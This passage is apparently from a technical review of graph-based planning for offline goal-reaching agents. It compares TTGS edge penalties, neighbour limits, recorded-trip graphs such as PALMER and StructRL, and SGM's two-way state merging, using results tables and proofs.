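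A neighbour limit can also break the graph where the remembered states are unevenly spread. If 20 states lie close together and each is limited to its five nearest successors, those successors may all be in the same cluster. No edge then leads out of the cluster, even if the next state outside it is well within the policy's range.

In the straight-line graphs that Opryshko and colleagues compared with TTGS, large limits allowed false shortcuts, but the smallest limits also failed. The table shows the full range of limits for HIQL in the giant humanoid and ant mazes with "stitch" data.

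| Neighbours kept | Humanoid: no path | Humanoid: success | Ant: no path | Ant: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 3.2% | 100% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 64% | 28.1% | 100% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0% | 59.4% | 60% | 29.2% |
| 20 | 0% | 18.8% | 0% | 66.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 3.2% | 0% | 9.6% |

With a limit of two neighbours, the graph never contained a path, and success was the same as for HIQL without a graph. The best limit was 10 for the humanoid and 20 for the ant, and each of these limits did poorly in the other maze. A value in between might have worked for both, but none was tested.

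### A penalty instead of a cut

TTGS keeps every edge but makes the long ones very expensive. Below a threshold t, an edge costs its learned distance x. From t upwards, its cost is

$$p(x) = x \cdot 1000^{x/t}$$

With t = 24, ten hops of 12 steps have a total weight of 120. A single hop of 30 steps has a weight of $30 \times 1000^{1.25}$, or about 169,000, so the planner picks the ten short hops even though together they are four times as long.

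The edge weight also jumps at the threshold. An edge just under 24 steps has a weight just under 24, an edge of exactly 24 steps has a weight of 24,000, and an edge of 29 steps has a weight of about 122,000. TTGS normally uses 4,000 nodes, and a path through all of them in hops of less than 24 steps would have a total weight below 96,000. The planner therefore uses an edge of 29 steps or more only if no path made entirely of edges under 24 steps exists. When such a path exists, the penalty works almost exactly like a hard cap.

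The difference appears when a hard cap would leave no path. TTGS can still cross the gap, but its weighting strongly favours short hops. Two hops of 30 steps have a total weight of about 337,000, while one hop of 60 has a weight of about 1.9 billion. The planner therefore tends to choose the route whose longest hop is as short as possible, much as the automatic cap does.

Opryshko and colleagues used HIQL to compare the penalty with a hard cap at the same threshold. The last column shows how often the hard cap left no path.

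| Maze and data | Penalty | Hard cap | No path with hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giant point, navigate | 71% | 65% | 8% |
| Giant point, stitch | 81% | 66% | 25% |
| Giant ant, navigate | 66% | 67% | 11% |
| Giant ant, stitch | 79% | 2% | 99% |
| Large ant, explore | 27% | 53% | 0% |
| Giant humanoid, navigate | 85% | 57% | 47% |
| Giant humanoid, stitch | 78% | 14% | 84% |

The hard cap hurt performance most where it most often left no path. In the giant ant maze with "stitch" data, it left no path in 99% of episodes, so nearly every TTGS plan there must have included at least one edge above the threshold. The agent still reached 79% of its goals with those plans. Most of those long edges must therefore have been passable, and the hard cap was removing edges that the agent needed.

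Opryshko and colleagues suggest that the graph breaks up because the critic underestimates the length of some necessary edges. But a cap removes edges with long learned distances, so the critic must be overestimating their length.

The hard cap's advantage in the large ant maze is probably noise. The graph always contained a path there, so the two methods should have produced nearly the same plans. Success in this maze also varied widely between training runs, and in a separate experiment with the same settings, TTGS scored 60% instead of 27%.

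They also tried the raw distances, without a penalty or a cap, and success on the "stitch" tasks was clearly lower. This shows that the planner needs some rule against long edges, but not that false short edges caused the failures. When every pair of states has an edge, one edge connects the first node to the last, and if the distances are consistent, no other path is shorter. The planner may then give the agent hardly any useful waypoints, even if the critic is perfectly accurate.

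### Large gains, with some exceptions

Opryshko and colleagues added TTGS to five methods without retraining any of them. The methods were HIQL, GCIQL, QRL, SAW, which distils a two-level policy into a single one, and OTA, which learns values on two time scales. The table shows success without and with TTGS in the giant mazes with "stitch" data, averaged over eight training runs.

| Method | Point maze | Ant maze | Humanoid maze |
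|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 0.0% → 80.9% | 1.4% → 78.6% | 4.4% → 78.1% |
| GCIQL | 0.0% → 98.0% | 0.0% → 32.7% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| QRL | 55.3% → 93.2% | 2.0% → 52.2% | 0.5% → 4.1% |
| SAW | 6.8% → 82.3% | 0.0% → 36.8% | 0.0% → 79.8% |
| OTA | 42.9% → 86.8% | 35.2% → 71.0% | 81.6% → 88.8% |

HIQL, SAW and OTA already learn to choose subgoals during training, yet planning still helped them a lot. In the humanoid maze, GCIQL gained nothing because its policy was unreliable even on short hops. Planning also helped when camera images replaced coordinates, raising HIQL from 0.2% to 32.2% in the giant ant maze, although GCIQL stayed at zero.

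TTGS adds little computation. Building the graph took about 35 seconds on one graphics card, or 100 seconds with images. Finding a path usually took about a second or less per episode, and choosing each action took about 1.5 milliseconds longer. The agent also needs to keep the 4,000 remembered states, which is 0.4% of an OGBench dataset.

In Opryshko and colleagues' experiments, adding TTGS to QRL lowered success from 62% to 40% in the medium ant maze with "stitch" data. They do not explain this drop, which is an exception to their claim that there is "no performance risk in trying" TTGS because it falls back on the original policy when it cannot help. QRL reached most goals in this maze without waypoints, so bad waypoints could do more harm there than in a maze where it almost always failed.

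### Choosing the threshold

TTGS has a second setting, T, which controls how far ahead the agent aims. At each step, the agent heads for the furthest waypoint on the path that the critic predicts is within T steps. If there is none, it heads for the next waypoint. Once the goal is within T steps, it goes straight there. When Opryshko and colleagues always used the next waypoint instead, success fell, especially in the giant point maze. They suspect very close waypoints make the agent's movements less efficient, which fits what Bagatella and Martius saw in their maze.

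They varied both settings for HIQL in the giant mazes with "stitch" data:

| Threshold t | Look-ahead T | Point maze | Ant maze | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 52.2% |
| 24 | 24 | 57.2% | 40.9% | 65.5% |
| 24 | 48 | 80.9% | 19.0% | 78.1% |
| 24 | 96 | 62.6% | 2.2% | 79.8% |
| 48 | 96 | 52.0% | 1.1% | 76.8% |

In the ant maze, success fell from 78.6% at t = 12 to 1.1% at t = 48, only partly because of the higher threshold. With t fixed at 24, raising T from 24 to 96 cut success from 40.9% to 2.2%. In the humanoid maze, the longer settings worked better. The ant figures also vary between experiments. With t = 24 and T = 48, success was 19% in this one and 48% in another.

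Opryshko and colleagues argue that t is easier to tune than the number of neighbours, k, and note that TTGS scored about 77% in both the humanoid and the ant maze without a separate choice of k for each. But they did choose t separately, using 24 for the humanoid and 12 for the ant.

They recommend first looking at the planned paths, which requires no trips in the environment. If a path consists of very many tiny hops, t is too small, and if it contains long, unreliable hops, t is too large. In their own experiments, however, they then ran the promising settings with one training run and kept the one that performed best, so their choice did depend on trips. For SAW, they used t = 24 and T = 48 everywhere without tuning and still got the large gains in the table, which is better evidence that TTGS can work on a new task without much adjustment.

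Deleting a false edge from the graph isn't enough if the agent still uses the critic to choose waypoints under the look-ahead rule. Suppose a developer has deleted the false edge from place 2 to place 11, so the plan correctly follows the corridor from 1 to 12. With T = 24, the agent at place 2 looks for the furthest waypoint within 24 predicted steps. The critic still predicts that place 11 is only 3 steps away, so the agent heads for it and runs into the wall.

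### False edges below the threshold

The penalty depends only on the predicted distance. If the critic predicts 40 steps for a trip of 300, TTGS with t = 24 gives that edge a very large weight. If it predicts 10 steps for the same trip, the edge gets a weight of 10, the same as a correct edge of that length. A length cap has the same limitation, and a neighbour limit is more likely to keep such an edge than one with a longer predicted distance.

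The penalty can even steer the planner towards a false short edge. In the corridor without places 7 to 9, the predicted length of the correct hop from 6 to 10 is 12 steps, and that of the route through the wall is 18. With t = 12, the penalty raises the hop's length to 12,000 but leaves the false route at 18, so the planner takes the false route. Without the penalty, it would have taken the correct hop.

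This matters for Opryshko and colleagues' main claim that ordinary critics are accurate enough over short distances to support planning, and that the ensembles and special training of earlier methods are often unnecessary. The results for five methods are good evidence for this in OGBench's mazes, and the small triangle-inequality violations at short range are consistent with it. But Opryshko and colleagues did not count false short edges or test whether an ensemble would have improved TTGS further. They also did not test TTGS in environments like those where SoRB and SPTM had failed, with very thin walls or identical views.

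Straight-line distances, which ignore walls, did surprisingly well in the same mazes. With these distances and the penalty, HIQL reached 83% of its goals in the giant point maze with "stitch" data, 60% in the ant maze and 73% in the humanoid maze. With the critic's distances, it reached 81%, 79% and 78%. If a measure that ignores walls can come this close, the mazes are not a hard test of whether a planner can cope with false edges through walls. The straight-line results also show how the penalty performs without the critic's distances. It did better than the best neighbour limit for the humanoid (73% against 59%) but not for the ant (60% against 67%).

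The manipulation tasks give the claim little support. Adding TTGS to GCIQL raised success from 50% to 52% in one task and from 12% to 13% in another, and left it at 4% and 10% in the other two. Opryshko and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which contain few or no states between the start and the goal according to the critic. But this explanation relies on the critic's distances, whose accuracy is in question. They also suggest that a better-trained critic might identify useful intermediate states that are already in the data but look too far away. If so, the ordinary critic was not good enough for planning in those tasks because it overestimated distances.

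## Drawing edges only where recorded experience supports them

Caps, neighbour limits and penalties all rely on the critic's prediction. A planner can instead check the replay buffer and draw an edge only if the agent has already made that trip or a nearly identical one. In the corridor example, the false edge from place 2 to place 11 would not appear, because no recorded trip passes through the wall.

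It is hard to define "nearly identical". In a continuous environment, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the planner needs a rule for treating two states as the same. If that rule is wrong, the graph will again contain false edges.

### A recorded trip for every edge

Beker, Mohammadi and Zamir (2022), in *PALMER*, attach a short recorded trip to every edge. To decide whether to connect state s to state t, PALMER does the following:

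1. It finds all stored states close to s and all stored states close to t.
2. It collects the recorded trips that start close to s and end close to t, up to a length limit.
3. It keeps the shortest of these trips and uses its number of steps as the length of the edge. If there is no such trip, it draws no edge.

An encoder turns each observation into a vector, and two states count as close if the straight-line distance between their vectors is below a fixed radius. Beker and colleagues train the encoder using a critic that predicts how long it takes to get from one state to another. If the predicted trip is short in both directions, training pulls the vectors to within the radius, and otherwise it pushes them further apart. They based the settings on consecutive recorded states, so "close" means roughly one step apart.

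PALMER therefore still depends on a critic, but only to tell nearby states from distant ones. Beker and colleagues consider the critic's values good enough for that, but too inaccurate to measure how far apart two states are. If the critic wrongly rates two distant states as near in both directions, the encoder can learn the same mistake.

Once the graph is complete, PALMER finds the shortest path and joins the recorded trips along it into one trajectory. The policy heads for the next state on this trajectory, and PALMER plans again after every step.

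### PALMER against SoRB and SPTM

The main comparison took place in a clover-shaped ViZDoom maze. The agent saw four images, one in each compass direction, and each action moved it a fixed distance north, south, east or west. All the training data came from a single random walk of 300,000 steps. Beker and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of start and goal at each straight-line distance from 0 to 14 moves. Because of the walls, a goal 14 moves away in a straight line took about 42 steps to reach, and the agent was allowed 56.

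PALMER did better than SoRB and SPTM, although Beker and colleagues show the success rates only as curves. They say the other two planners failed because their policies got stuck on thin columns and because false short edges misled the search.

They also drew each method's graph on the map, using 250 stored states. For each method, they chose the threshold by hand to leave as few false edges as possible without breaking the graph into many pieces. SoRB's graph still had edges that crossed walls, while PALMER's had no visible false edges. This is the most direct evidence that recorded trips help, but it comes from inspecting one maze by eye, without counting the false edges.

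The comparison of success rates is weaker evidence, because Beker and colleagues tested both SPTM and SoRB without some of their original components. SPTM lacked its method of tracking the agent's position over time and its rule for choosing waypoints. SoRB had an ensemble but lacked its distributional critic, and Eysenbach and colleagues had found that SoRB did worse than random actions without that critic. Beker and colleagues acknowledge that their changes probably lowered SoRB's results. However, PALMER used the same kind of critic trained on the same data, so the comparison still suggests that recorded trips can make a poor critic usable for planning.

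A second test used scans of two real apartments, of 62 and 75 square metres, with a random walk of 150,000 steps in each. Beker and colleagues trained the encoder in only one apartment, but PALMER could plan in both. The policies from SoRB and SPTM almost never reached a goal more than about two moves away, so they left both methods out of the plots. PALMER's policy had the same short range, but its waypoints were close enough for it to follow. Since SoRB and SPTM failed on short hops, this test provides no evidence about false edges in their graphs.

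In Maze2D, a set of point mazes, PALMER earned higher total rewards than Diffuser, which generates whole trajectories, in the medium maze (416 against 333) and the large one (361 against 328). Diffuser did better in the smallest maze, with 182 against PALMER's 132. The comparison did not include SoRB or SPTM.

### What a graph of observed transitions guarantees

*Value Memory Graph* (Zhu, Li and Elhoseiny, 2022) also builds edges from recordings. Its method, VMG, merges recorded states into a node if their learned vectors lie within a fixed radius of the node's centre. It draws an edge between two nodes if any recorded step leads from a state in one to a state in the other. On two datasets from the large ant mazes of D4RL, a benchmark older than OGBench, VMG scored 67 and 74 out of 100, while the best method without a graph scored 40 and 48.

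Nowak (2026), in *StructRL*, works out when the agent can follow a path through such a graph. The designer chooses which features define a node. DoorKey, for example, is a grid puzzle in which the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to the goal. Each node records the agent's position and heading, the object it carries and the state of the doors. StructRL adds an edge only after the agent has experienced the transition, never during planning.

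The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The environment is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- If two states belong to the same node, the same action takes both of them to the same next node.
- Either all states in a node are goals or none are.
- The trip ends when the agent reaches the goal.

If these hold, the agent can carry out any path of observed transitions to the goal, starting from any state in the path's first node. The proof goes one step at a time. Whichever state the agent starts in, the first recorded action takes it to the path's second node. The second action then takes it to the third node, and so on. Every observed path is therefore a real path, and the shortest observed path cannot be shorter than the true distance:

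$$d_{\text{observed}}(s, g) \ge d(s, g)$$

A planner with this guarantee can overestimate the length of a trip but never underestimate it, so it has no false short edges. However, the guarantee holds only if each state includes everything that affects the result of an action. In a task with a time limit, that can include the remaining time.

Nowak lists three things that can fail independently. The abstraction fails if states in the same node lead to different next nodes. Support fails if the agent has never made a transition that the plan needs. Execution fails if the agent cannot reliably carry out a planned step. Nowak does not test execution because the actions in the experiments count as executable.

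The abstraction fails in PointMaze, where the agent pushes a ball through a maze. StructRL divides the maze into square cells and uses each cell as a node, which leaves out the ball's speed and its exact position within the cell. To test this, Nowak repeated each randomly chosen compass action for ten steps and recorded which cell the ball entered next. For a given cell and action, the most common next cell accounted for only 59% of transitions on average, compared with 100% in DoorKey. If each transition in a ten-transition plan had an independent 59% chance of going as planned, the whole plan would work about 0.5% of the time.

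The graph was still useful in PointMaze as a rough guide. Nowak trained a policy to move in directions taken from the graph. In the seven runs that found the goal during exploration, the final success rate was 100% with these directions and 17% without them. The policy observes the ball's exact position and velocity, so it can correct for details the graph leaves out.

A coarser abstraction hurt performance more in DoorKey. When Nowak removed the agent's heading from the nodes, the graph policy never succeeded. Along the best route, 39% of the merged nodes contained states that needed conflicting actions.

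### How state matching brings the false edge back

Suppose a corridor runs from A through B and C to D. Going from A to B takes 1 step, as does going from C to D, but going from B to C takes 60. B and C look identical (perceptual aliasing). The replay buffer contains one recorded step from A to B and another from C to D.

If the planner merges B and C into a single node M, the graph contains the edges A→M and M→D, both from real transitions. But together they form a path that does not exist:

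| Route from A to D | Steps |
|---|---|
| Planned: A, M, D | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Real: A, B, C, D | 1 + 60 + 1 = 62 |

The agent walks from A to B, and the planner then sends it to D as if D were 1 step away, when it is 61. No network estimated the distance from A to D. The error came from treating B and C as the same state, which breaks the assumption that the same action leads from both to the same next node.

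PALMER keeps B and C as separate nodes but can make the same mistake. When it looks for a trip from B to D, it finds C among the states that resemble B. It retrieves the recorded step from C to D and draws a 1-step edge from B to D.

In general, a plan of this kind consists of recorded trips with lengths $\ell_i$, separated by gaps. If $h_i$ is the true number of steps across each gap, then in a deterministic environment

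$$d(s, g) \le \sum_i \ell_i + \sum_i h_i$$

The planner counts only the recorded trips, so its total can be too short by at most the sum of the gaps, which is 60 steps in the example. Small gaps do little harm. A PALMER plan has a gap at both ends of each recorded trip, so if every gap is at most 1 step, a plan with 20 edges is at most 40 steps too short. The policy also never has to cross a large gap.

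False matches are more likely in a large buffer. If the encoder wrongly matched one image in 100,000, each state would have about three false matches among 300,000 stored images. PALMER then keeps the shortest recorded trip between any of the matches, which favours false matches just as shortest-path search favours distances that are too short. Beker and colleagues show that a larger matching radius makes the retrieved trips shorter.

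The threshold for a match is therefore as important as a length cap. *Learning to Reach Goals via Diffusion* (2023) joins recordings wherever two states are similar enough, and warns that a loose threshold produces actions that do not fit the states at the joint. It requires a cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, a value chosen to give two or three joints per trajectory. VMG uses a looser threshold in the ant mazes. Its radius is 0.8, so two states in the same node can be up to 1.6 apart, although training only pushes unrelated states at least 1 apart. Zhu and colleagues found in a robot kitchen task that a larger radius gave a smaller graph but worse performance.

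Matching states by their coordinates can also produce false shortcuts. Beker and colleagues argue that for positions in space, straight-line distance is a good guide to whether a nearby state is easy to reach, but two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall can be close in a straight line and far apart by any open route. *ASTRO* (2025), which also joins recorded trajectories, criticises straight-line matching because it can select targets behind walls that the agent cannot reach in the time allowed.

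### Shortcuts that nobody has taken

A graph of recorded trips also leaves out real shortcuts that the agent has never used. Suppose the wall between places 2 and 11 has a door that takes 3 steps to walk through. If no recorded trip passes through the door, the agent still gets from 1 to 12, but its plan follows the corridor for 33 steps when 9 would be enough.

Missing recordings can also leave the agent without a plan. A single recorded walk from place 1 to place 12 supports all 66 forward trips but none of the 66 trips back, even if the corridor is equally easy to walk both ways. Zhu and colleagues list the lack of new edges as a limitation of VMG when data are scarce. Nowak stresses that a missing edge means "unsupported", not "impossible". StructRL sends the agent to try new actions.

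Even in a small puzzle, recorded experience can leave many states with no path to the goal in the graph. After 60,000 steps in the 6 × 6 version of DoorKey, StructRL's graph contained such a path from only 35% of the states the agent could reach. An agent that followed the graph where possible and acted at random elsewhere solved the puzzle from 82% of all reachable states, compared with about 40% for random actions alone.

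When the agent reached a state where the graph had no recorded action, using StructRL's learned policy lowered success by 39 percentage points compared with acting at random. These cases made up only about 5% of the test, and the policy network was poor, so this is limited evidence against learned guesses in general. By contrast, TTGS did well in OGBench's mazes using learned distances between states from different recordings.

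Recorded trips can also be much longer than necessary. A random walk typically needs about 100 steps to get 10 steps away from its start, because it keeps doubling back. In PALMER's ViZDoom maze, the length of the retrieved trips grew roughly exponentially with the distance to the goal. After Beker and colleagues had the agent carry out its plans and store the successful trips, the growth became roughly linear.

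### When recorded edges are the better choice

Restricting a graph to recorded edges makes the most sense when the environment is deterministic and the recordings are dense. In a deterministic environment, one observation is enough to establish an edge, and dense recordings probably include most useful transitions. If the recordings are sparse, a learned distance can suggest connections that no recording contains. Using these connections may be worth the risk of a false shortcut if the agent can recover from a bad plan.

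The density of the recordings depends on the number of features as well as the number of steps. A million states spread evenly over two features, each divided into ten intervals, would put 10,000 states in each of the 100 boxes. With ten features, only about one box in 10,000 would contain a state. Exact matching would then find almost no places to join recordings, so the planner would again depend on a network, in this case a learned encoder that decides which differences between states to ignore.

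Noisy dynamics weaken the evidence from a single recording. In the teleport maze, one lucky trip through the black hole would create a direct edge to the best exit. VMG would give this edge a probability of 1, as it does every recorded edge. StructRL estimates probabilities by counting how often each result occurred. Its estimate would also be 1 after one lucky trip, but after 30 trips it would typically be within about 9 percentage points of the true one in three. Dense recordings can therefore compensate for noise, although Nowak gives no guarantee for this case. With sparse recordings of a noisy environment, a critic does not solve the problem, because it learns from the same lucky trips.

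None of these experiments compares recorded edges with a full-strength planner that uses learned distances on the same data, so the choice rests more on these arguments than on measurements.

*NEEDLEWORK* (2026) takes an intermediate approach for robot recordings. One network generates a sequence of actions that might connect two recorded observations, and a second network, the verifier, predicts whether those actions will reach the target and in how many steps. This allows unrecorded connections, including shortcuts around detours. The verifier has more information than a pair of states because it evaluates a specific sequence of actions, but it is still a learned network and can also wrongly predict that the robot will reach the target.

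## Merging similar states: two-way consistency and its guarantee

A graph with fewer nodes can contain far fewer false edges, because the number of ordered pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. If a critic wrongly rates 0.1% of ordered pairs as near, a graph with 1,000 nodes contains about 999 false edges, while one with 100 nodes contains about 10.

The ViZDoom graphs that Emmons and colleagues built closely follow this arithmetic. When they kept a random 2,087 of the 20,100 images (10.4%), the number of edges fell from 1,734,524 to 18,921 (1.1% of the original).

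Random thinning removes correct and false edges at the same rate, so it doesn't lower the share of false edges. It does leave fewer false edges for the agent to find during cleanup, when it tries planned edges in the environment and deletes those it fails to cross.

Random thinning can also remove states the graph needs. Suppose only 5 of the 20,100 images show the doorway between two rooms. A random sample of 2,087 images misses all five 58% of the time, and the graph may then have no path between the rooms. Sparse Graphical Memory (SGM), a planner Emmons and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore drops a state only if a state already in the graph can replace it.

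### When one state can replace another

Earlier work on simplifying decision problems merges two states if every action has about the same value in both. A graph planner needs more than this, because its actions are the waypoints themselves. Dropping a state removes a waypoint that the planner could have chosen. SGM therefore compares two states both as starting points and as destinations:

$$C_{\text{out}}(s_1, s_2) = \max_w \left|d(s_1, w) - d(s_2, w)\right|$$

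$$C_{\text{in}}(s_1, s_2) = \max_{s_0} \left|d(s_0, s_1) - d(s_0, s_2)\right|$$

The first formula gives the largest difference between the two states' learned distances to any one waypoint w. The second gives the largest difference between their learned distances from any one start $s_0$. SGM merges the states if both numbers are at most a threshold τ, a test Emmons and colleagues call two-way consistency.

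The SGM paper illustrates two-way consistency with a bottle on a table. In a graph with nodes A, B and C, the agent can travel between A and B in both directions, and from B to C. A new image, D, looks much like B but shows the bottle about to fall off the table. The agent can get back to A from B but not from D. The distances from B and D to A therefore differ greatly, which makes $C_{\text{out}}$ large, so SGM keeps D as a separate node. If SGM merged D into B, the graph would contain a route from D back to A that the agent cannot follow, because it cannot save the bottle.

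With exact distances, the test is simpler than it looks. The two maxima run over the whole replay buffer, which includes $s_1$ and $s_2$. Choosing $s_2$ as the waypoint gives a difference of $d(s_1, s_2)$, because the distance from $s_2$ to itself is zero, and choosing $s_1$ gives $d(s_2, s_1)$. By the triangle inequality, no other waypoint can give a larger difference than the greater of these two. The same argument works for starting points, so

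$$C_{\text{out}} = C_{\text{in}} = \max\left(d(s_1, s_2),\ d(s_2, s_1)\right)$$

Two states then pass the test if the agent can get from each one to the other in at most τ steps, and either half of the test alone would be enough.

The comparisons with all other states matter because learned distances contain errors. Suppose the critic wrongly predicts 3 steps in both directions between places 2 and 11, which lie on opposite sides of the corridor's thin wall. With a threshold of 5, a planner that checked only those two distances would merge the places. The full test keeps them separate because place 2 is 3 steps from place 1, while place 11 is 30 steps from it.

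This protection fails when two places look identical. The critic then gives them the same distances to and from everything else, so both differences are zero and SGM merges them. Emmons and colleagues show a set of SafetyGym images that passed the test against one reference image. Most came from nearby positions, but one was a false match.

### Building the graph in one pass

Finding the smallest set of states that covers all the others is a version of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. SGM settles for a greedy method that goes through the replay buffer once:

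1. Take the next state from the buffer and compare it with every state already in the graph.
2. If it passes the two-way test with any of them, discard it.
3. Otherwise, add it as a node, with edges to and from the existing nodes wherever the learned distance is within the length cap.
4. After the last state, keep only the edges from each node to its k nearest successors.

The condition in step 2 of the paper's pseudocode appears to be reversed, since it adds a state that passes the test. As written, it would store the first state in the buffer and then only near-copies of it. The paper's text describes the opposite rule, which keeps the states that fail the test.

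The two-way test takes a lot of computation because each comparison involves distances to and from the whole buffer. SGM therefore compares the states' feature vectors first, which takes much less, and skips the two-way test for pairs whose vectors are very different. Once the graph was built, choosing an action in PointEnv took 0.08 seconds with SGM and 0.55 seconds with SoRB's dense graph.

In the corridor, neighbouring places are 3 steps apart. SGM's greedy method goes through them in order with a threshold of 5. If every learned distance is correct, it keeps places 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and each discarded place is 3 steps from a kept one.

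Now suppose the critic predicts 3 steps from place 2 to place 11 instead of 27. Place 2 no longer passes the test with place 1, because the learned distance to place 11 is 3 steps from place 2 and 30 from place 1. SGM therefore keeps place 2. It also keeps place 12, which no longer matches place 11 as a destination. The graph now has eight nodes instead of six, and it includes the false edge from 2 to 11. Because the test uses the largest difference, a single wrong distance can stop SGM from merging a redundant state.

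Merging works better when errors come in groups. If 20 remembered states on one side of a wall all have short learned distances to 20 states on the other side, the full graph contains 400 false edges in that direction. If SGM reduces each group to one node, only one false edge remains, and the agent can remove it after one failed attempt. Errors caused by walls and look-alike views probably come in groups, because a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. But if the critic gives both groups nearly the same distances to everything despite the wall, SGM merges them into one node, and cleanup has no edge between them to delete.

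In ViZDoom, two-way merging removed more of the long, probably false edges than any other stage of Emmons and colleagues' graph construction. That fits the idea that errors come in groups, but reducing the graph to about a tenth of its nodes would remove most of its false edges even if they didn't.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Emmons and colleagues prove that merging cannot make planned paths much longer. Take a start and a goal that are both still in the merged graph. In the full graph of all remembered states, let the shortest path between them be $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_{k+1}$, with k edges and a total learned length L. Let L′ be the learned length of the shortest path between them in the merged graph. Part (i) of Theorem 1 states that

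$$L' \le L + 2k\tau$$

Part (ii) adds an assumption about the critic. If every learned distance is within ε steps of the true one, and L* is the true length of the full graph's path, then

$$|L' - L^*| \le k\varepsilon + 2k\tau$$

The proof replaces each discarded state $s_j$ on the path with a kept state $s'_j$ that passed the test with it. Replacing the end of an edge adds at most τ to its length, because $C_{\text{in}} \le \tau$. Replacing the start adds at most another τ, because $C_{\text{out}} \le \tau$. For each edge, this gives

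$$d(s'_j, s'_{j+1}) \le d(s'_j, s_{j+1}) + \tau \le d(s_j, s_{j+1}) + 2\tau$$

Adding up the k edges gives a path through kept states that is at most 2kτ longer than the original. The shortest path in the merged graph is no longer than this path, which proves part (i). For part (ii), the learned length of the original path differs from its true length by at most kε, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit holds because merging adds no new distances, so L′ cannot be smaller than L.

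The result requires both halves of the test but assumes nothing about the distances, not even that they obey the triangle inequality. The limit can be loose, however. Emmons and colleagues used a threshold of 5 steps in PointEnv. A path of 20 edges, each 3 steps long, is 60 steps long, and the theorem allows the merged version to be as long as 260.

In ViZDoom, agents using SGM took fewer steps on average to reach their goals than agents using the other methods. But the averages cover only successful trips, and each method succeeded on a different set of goals.

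### What the theorem leaves open

Part (i) compares learned lengths, so it applies to false shortcuts as much as to real routes. In the corridor, the full graph's shortest path from 1 to 12 has three edges and a learned length of 9 steps. With a threshold of 1, part (i) guarantees that the merged graph has a path with a learned length of at most 9 + 6 = 15. Every correct route takes 33 steps, so the guaranteed path must use the false edge, and merging preserves the error.

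A reviewer of the submitted version of the paper by Emmons and colleagues made a related objection. The reviewer wrote that the theorem shows plans are near-optimal only if the critic is already accurate, and that an agent with an accurate critic could complete the task anyway. The reviewer asked for a bound that accounts for the critic's error, which part (ii) of the published theorem provides.

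But part (ii) needs a single ε that covers the worst error, so one false edge can make ε very large. The false edge in the corridor is 24 steps too short, so ε must be at least 24. For a path of three edges, kε is then at least 72, more than twice the true length of the trip. In ViZDoom and SafetyGym, the learned distances are classifier or similarity scores, not step counts, so they have no error in steps to use in the formula.

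Part (ii) also limits only the plan's predicted length, not the number of steps the agent takes to follow it. If the merged path has m edges, the agent could take another mε steps beyond the prediction, even if the policy makes every trip as efficiently as possible.

A further gap is that the proof ignores the length cap. It assumes that the edge between two replacement states exists, however long it is. With PointEnv's threshold of 5, a 3-step edge can become 3 + 5 + 5 = 13 steps long, and the cap of 10 then removes it. In general, the proof guarantees an edge's survival only if its original length is at most the cap minus 2τ:

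$$10 - 2 \times 5 = 0$$

With these settings, merging could remove an edge of any positive length if it replaces both ends. Many such edges may still survive, because merging can add less than 2τ to their length. In ViZDoom, where the cap and the threshold τ were both 2, the cap minus 2τ is negative. The limit on neighbours can also remove replacement edges. Emmons and colleagues tuned the settings to keep the graph connected, so the graphs worked in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

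### How the merging rules compared

SafetyGym provides the best test of the two-way rule itself. Emmons and colleagues built graphs there with five rules and measured how often the agent reached its goal before cleanup and after a million steps of cleanup.

| Rule for thinning the graph | Before cleanup | After cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: remove nodes and edges at random | 31.2% | 64.6% |
| Perceptual: merge states with similar features | 31.8% | 77.0% |
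| Incoming: test $C_{\text{in}}$ only | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Outgoing: test $C_{\text{out}}$ only | 28.7% | 86.8% |
| Two-way: test both | 38.2% | 92.9% |

Before cleanup, the rules performed about equally badly. Two-way merging was 7 percentage points ahead of random thinning, but each figure has an uncertainty of almost 4 points. After cleanup, the gap was 28 points, far beyond the uncertainty. Merging alone therefore did little to stop bad plans in this maze, but it produced a graph that the agent could repair.

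After cleanup, both one-way rules did 6 to 9 points worse than the two-way rule. With exact distances, all three would have merged the same pairs. SafetyGym's distances are far from exact because they come from a contrastive network, and these distances do not have to satisfy the triangle inequality or be zero between a state and itself. The second comparison helps there because it can reveal a mistake that the first one doesn't.

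The dense SafetyGym graph reached 68.2% after the same amount of cleanup, slightly better than the randomly thinned graph. Which nodes were kept evidently mattered more than how many. However, the random rule was at a disadvantage because it removed edges as well as nodes.

The paper gives two success rates for SGM in SafetyGym and doesn't explain the difference. The 92.9% in both results tables is safer to use than the 96.6% in the text.

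In ViZDoom, the graph with all the images did surprisingly well:

| Planner in ViZDoom | Up to 200 m | Up to 400 m | Up to 600 m | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a graph | 75.0% | 34.5% | 18.5% | 42.7% |
| SPTM, 2,087 random images | 70.0% | 34.0% | 14.0% | 39.3% |
| SPTM, all 20,100 images | 75% | 55% | 35% | 55.0% |
| SGM after 54,000 cleanup steps | 88.0% | 52.0% | 26.0% | 55.3% |
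| SGM after 114,000 cleanup steps | 92.0% | 64.0% | 26.0% | 60.7% |

The dense graph raised success by 16 points and did best on the most distant goals, even though it must contain many more false edges than the random sample. The extra images probably gave the policy shorter hops and better coverage of the maze. Emmons and colleagues treat this graph as an upper reference for SPTM rather than a practical planner, because it took hours to build.

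The reviewer also asked whether Emmons and colleagues made SPTM look worse than it should by using the random sample as their main SPTM baseline. The sampling did lower SPTM's result by about 16 points. Against the full graph, SGM's lead shrinks from 21 points to 6, with uncertainties of 4 points for SGM and 6.4 for the full graph. SGM's clearer achievement in ViZDoom is matching the dense graph with about a tenth of the nodes, once the agent has cleaned up the edges.

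### Landmarks that are far apart

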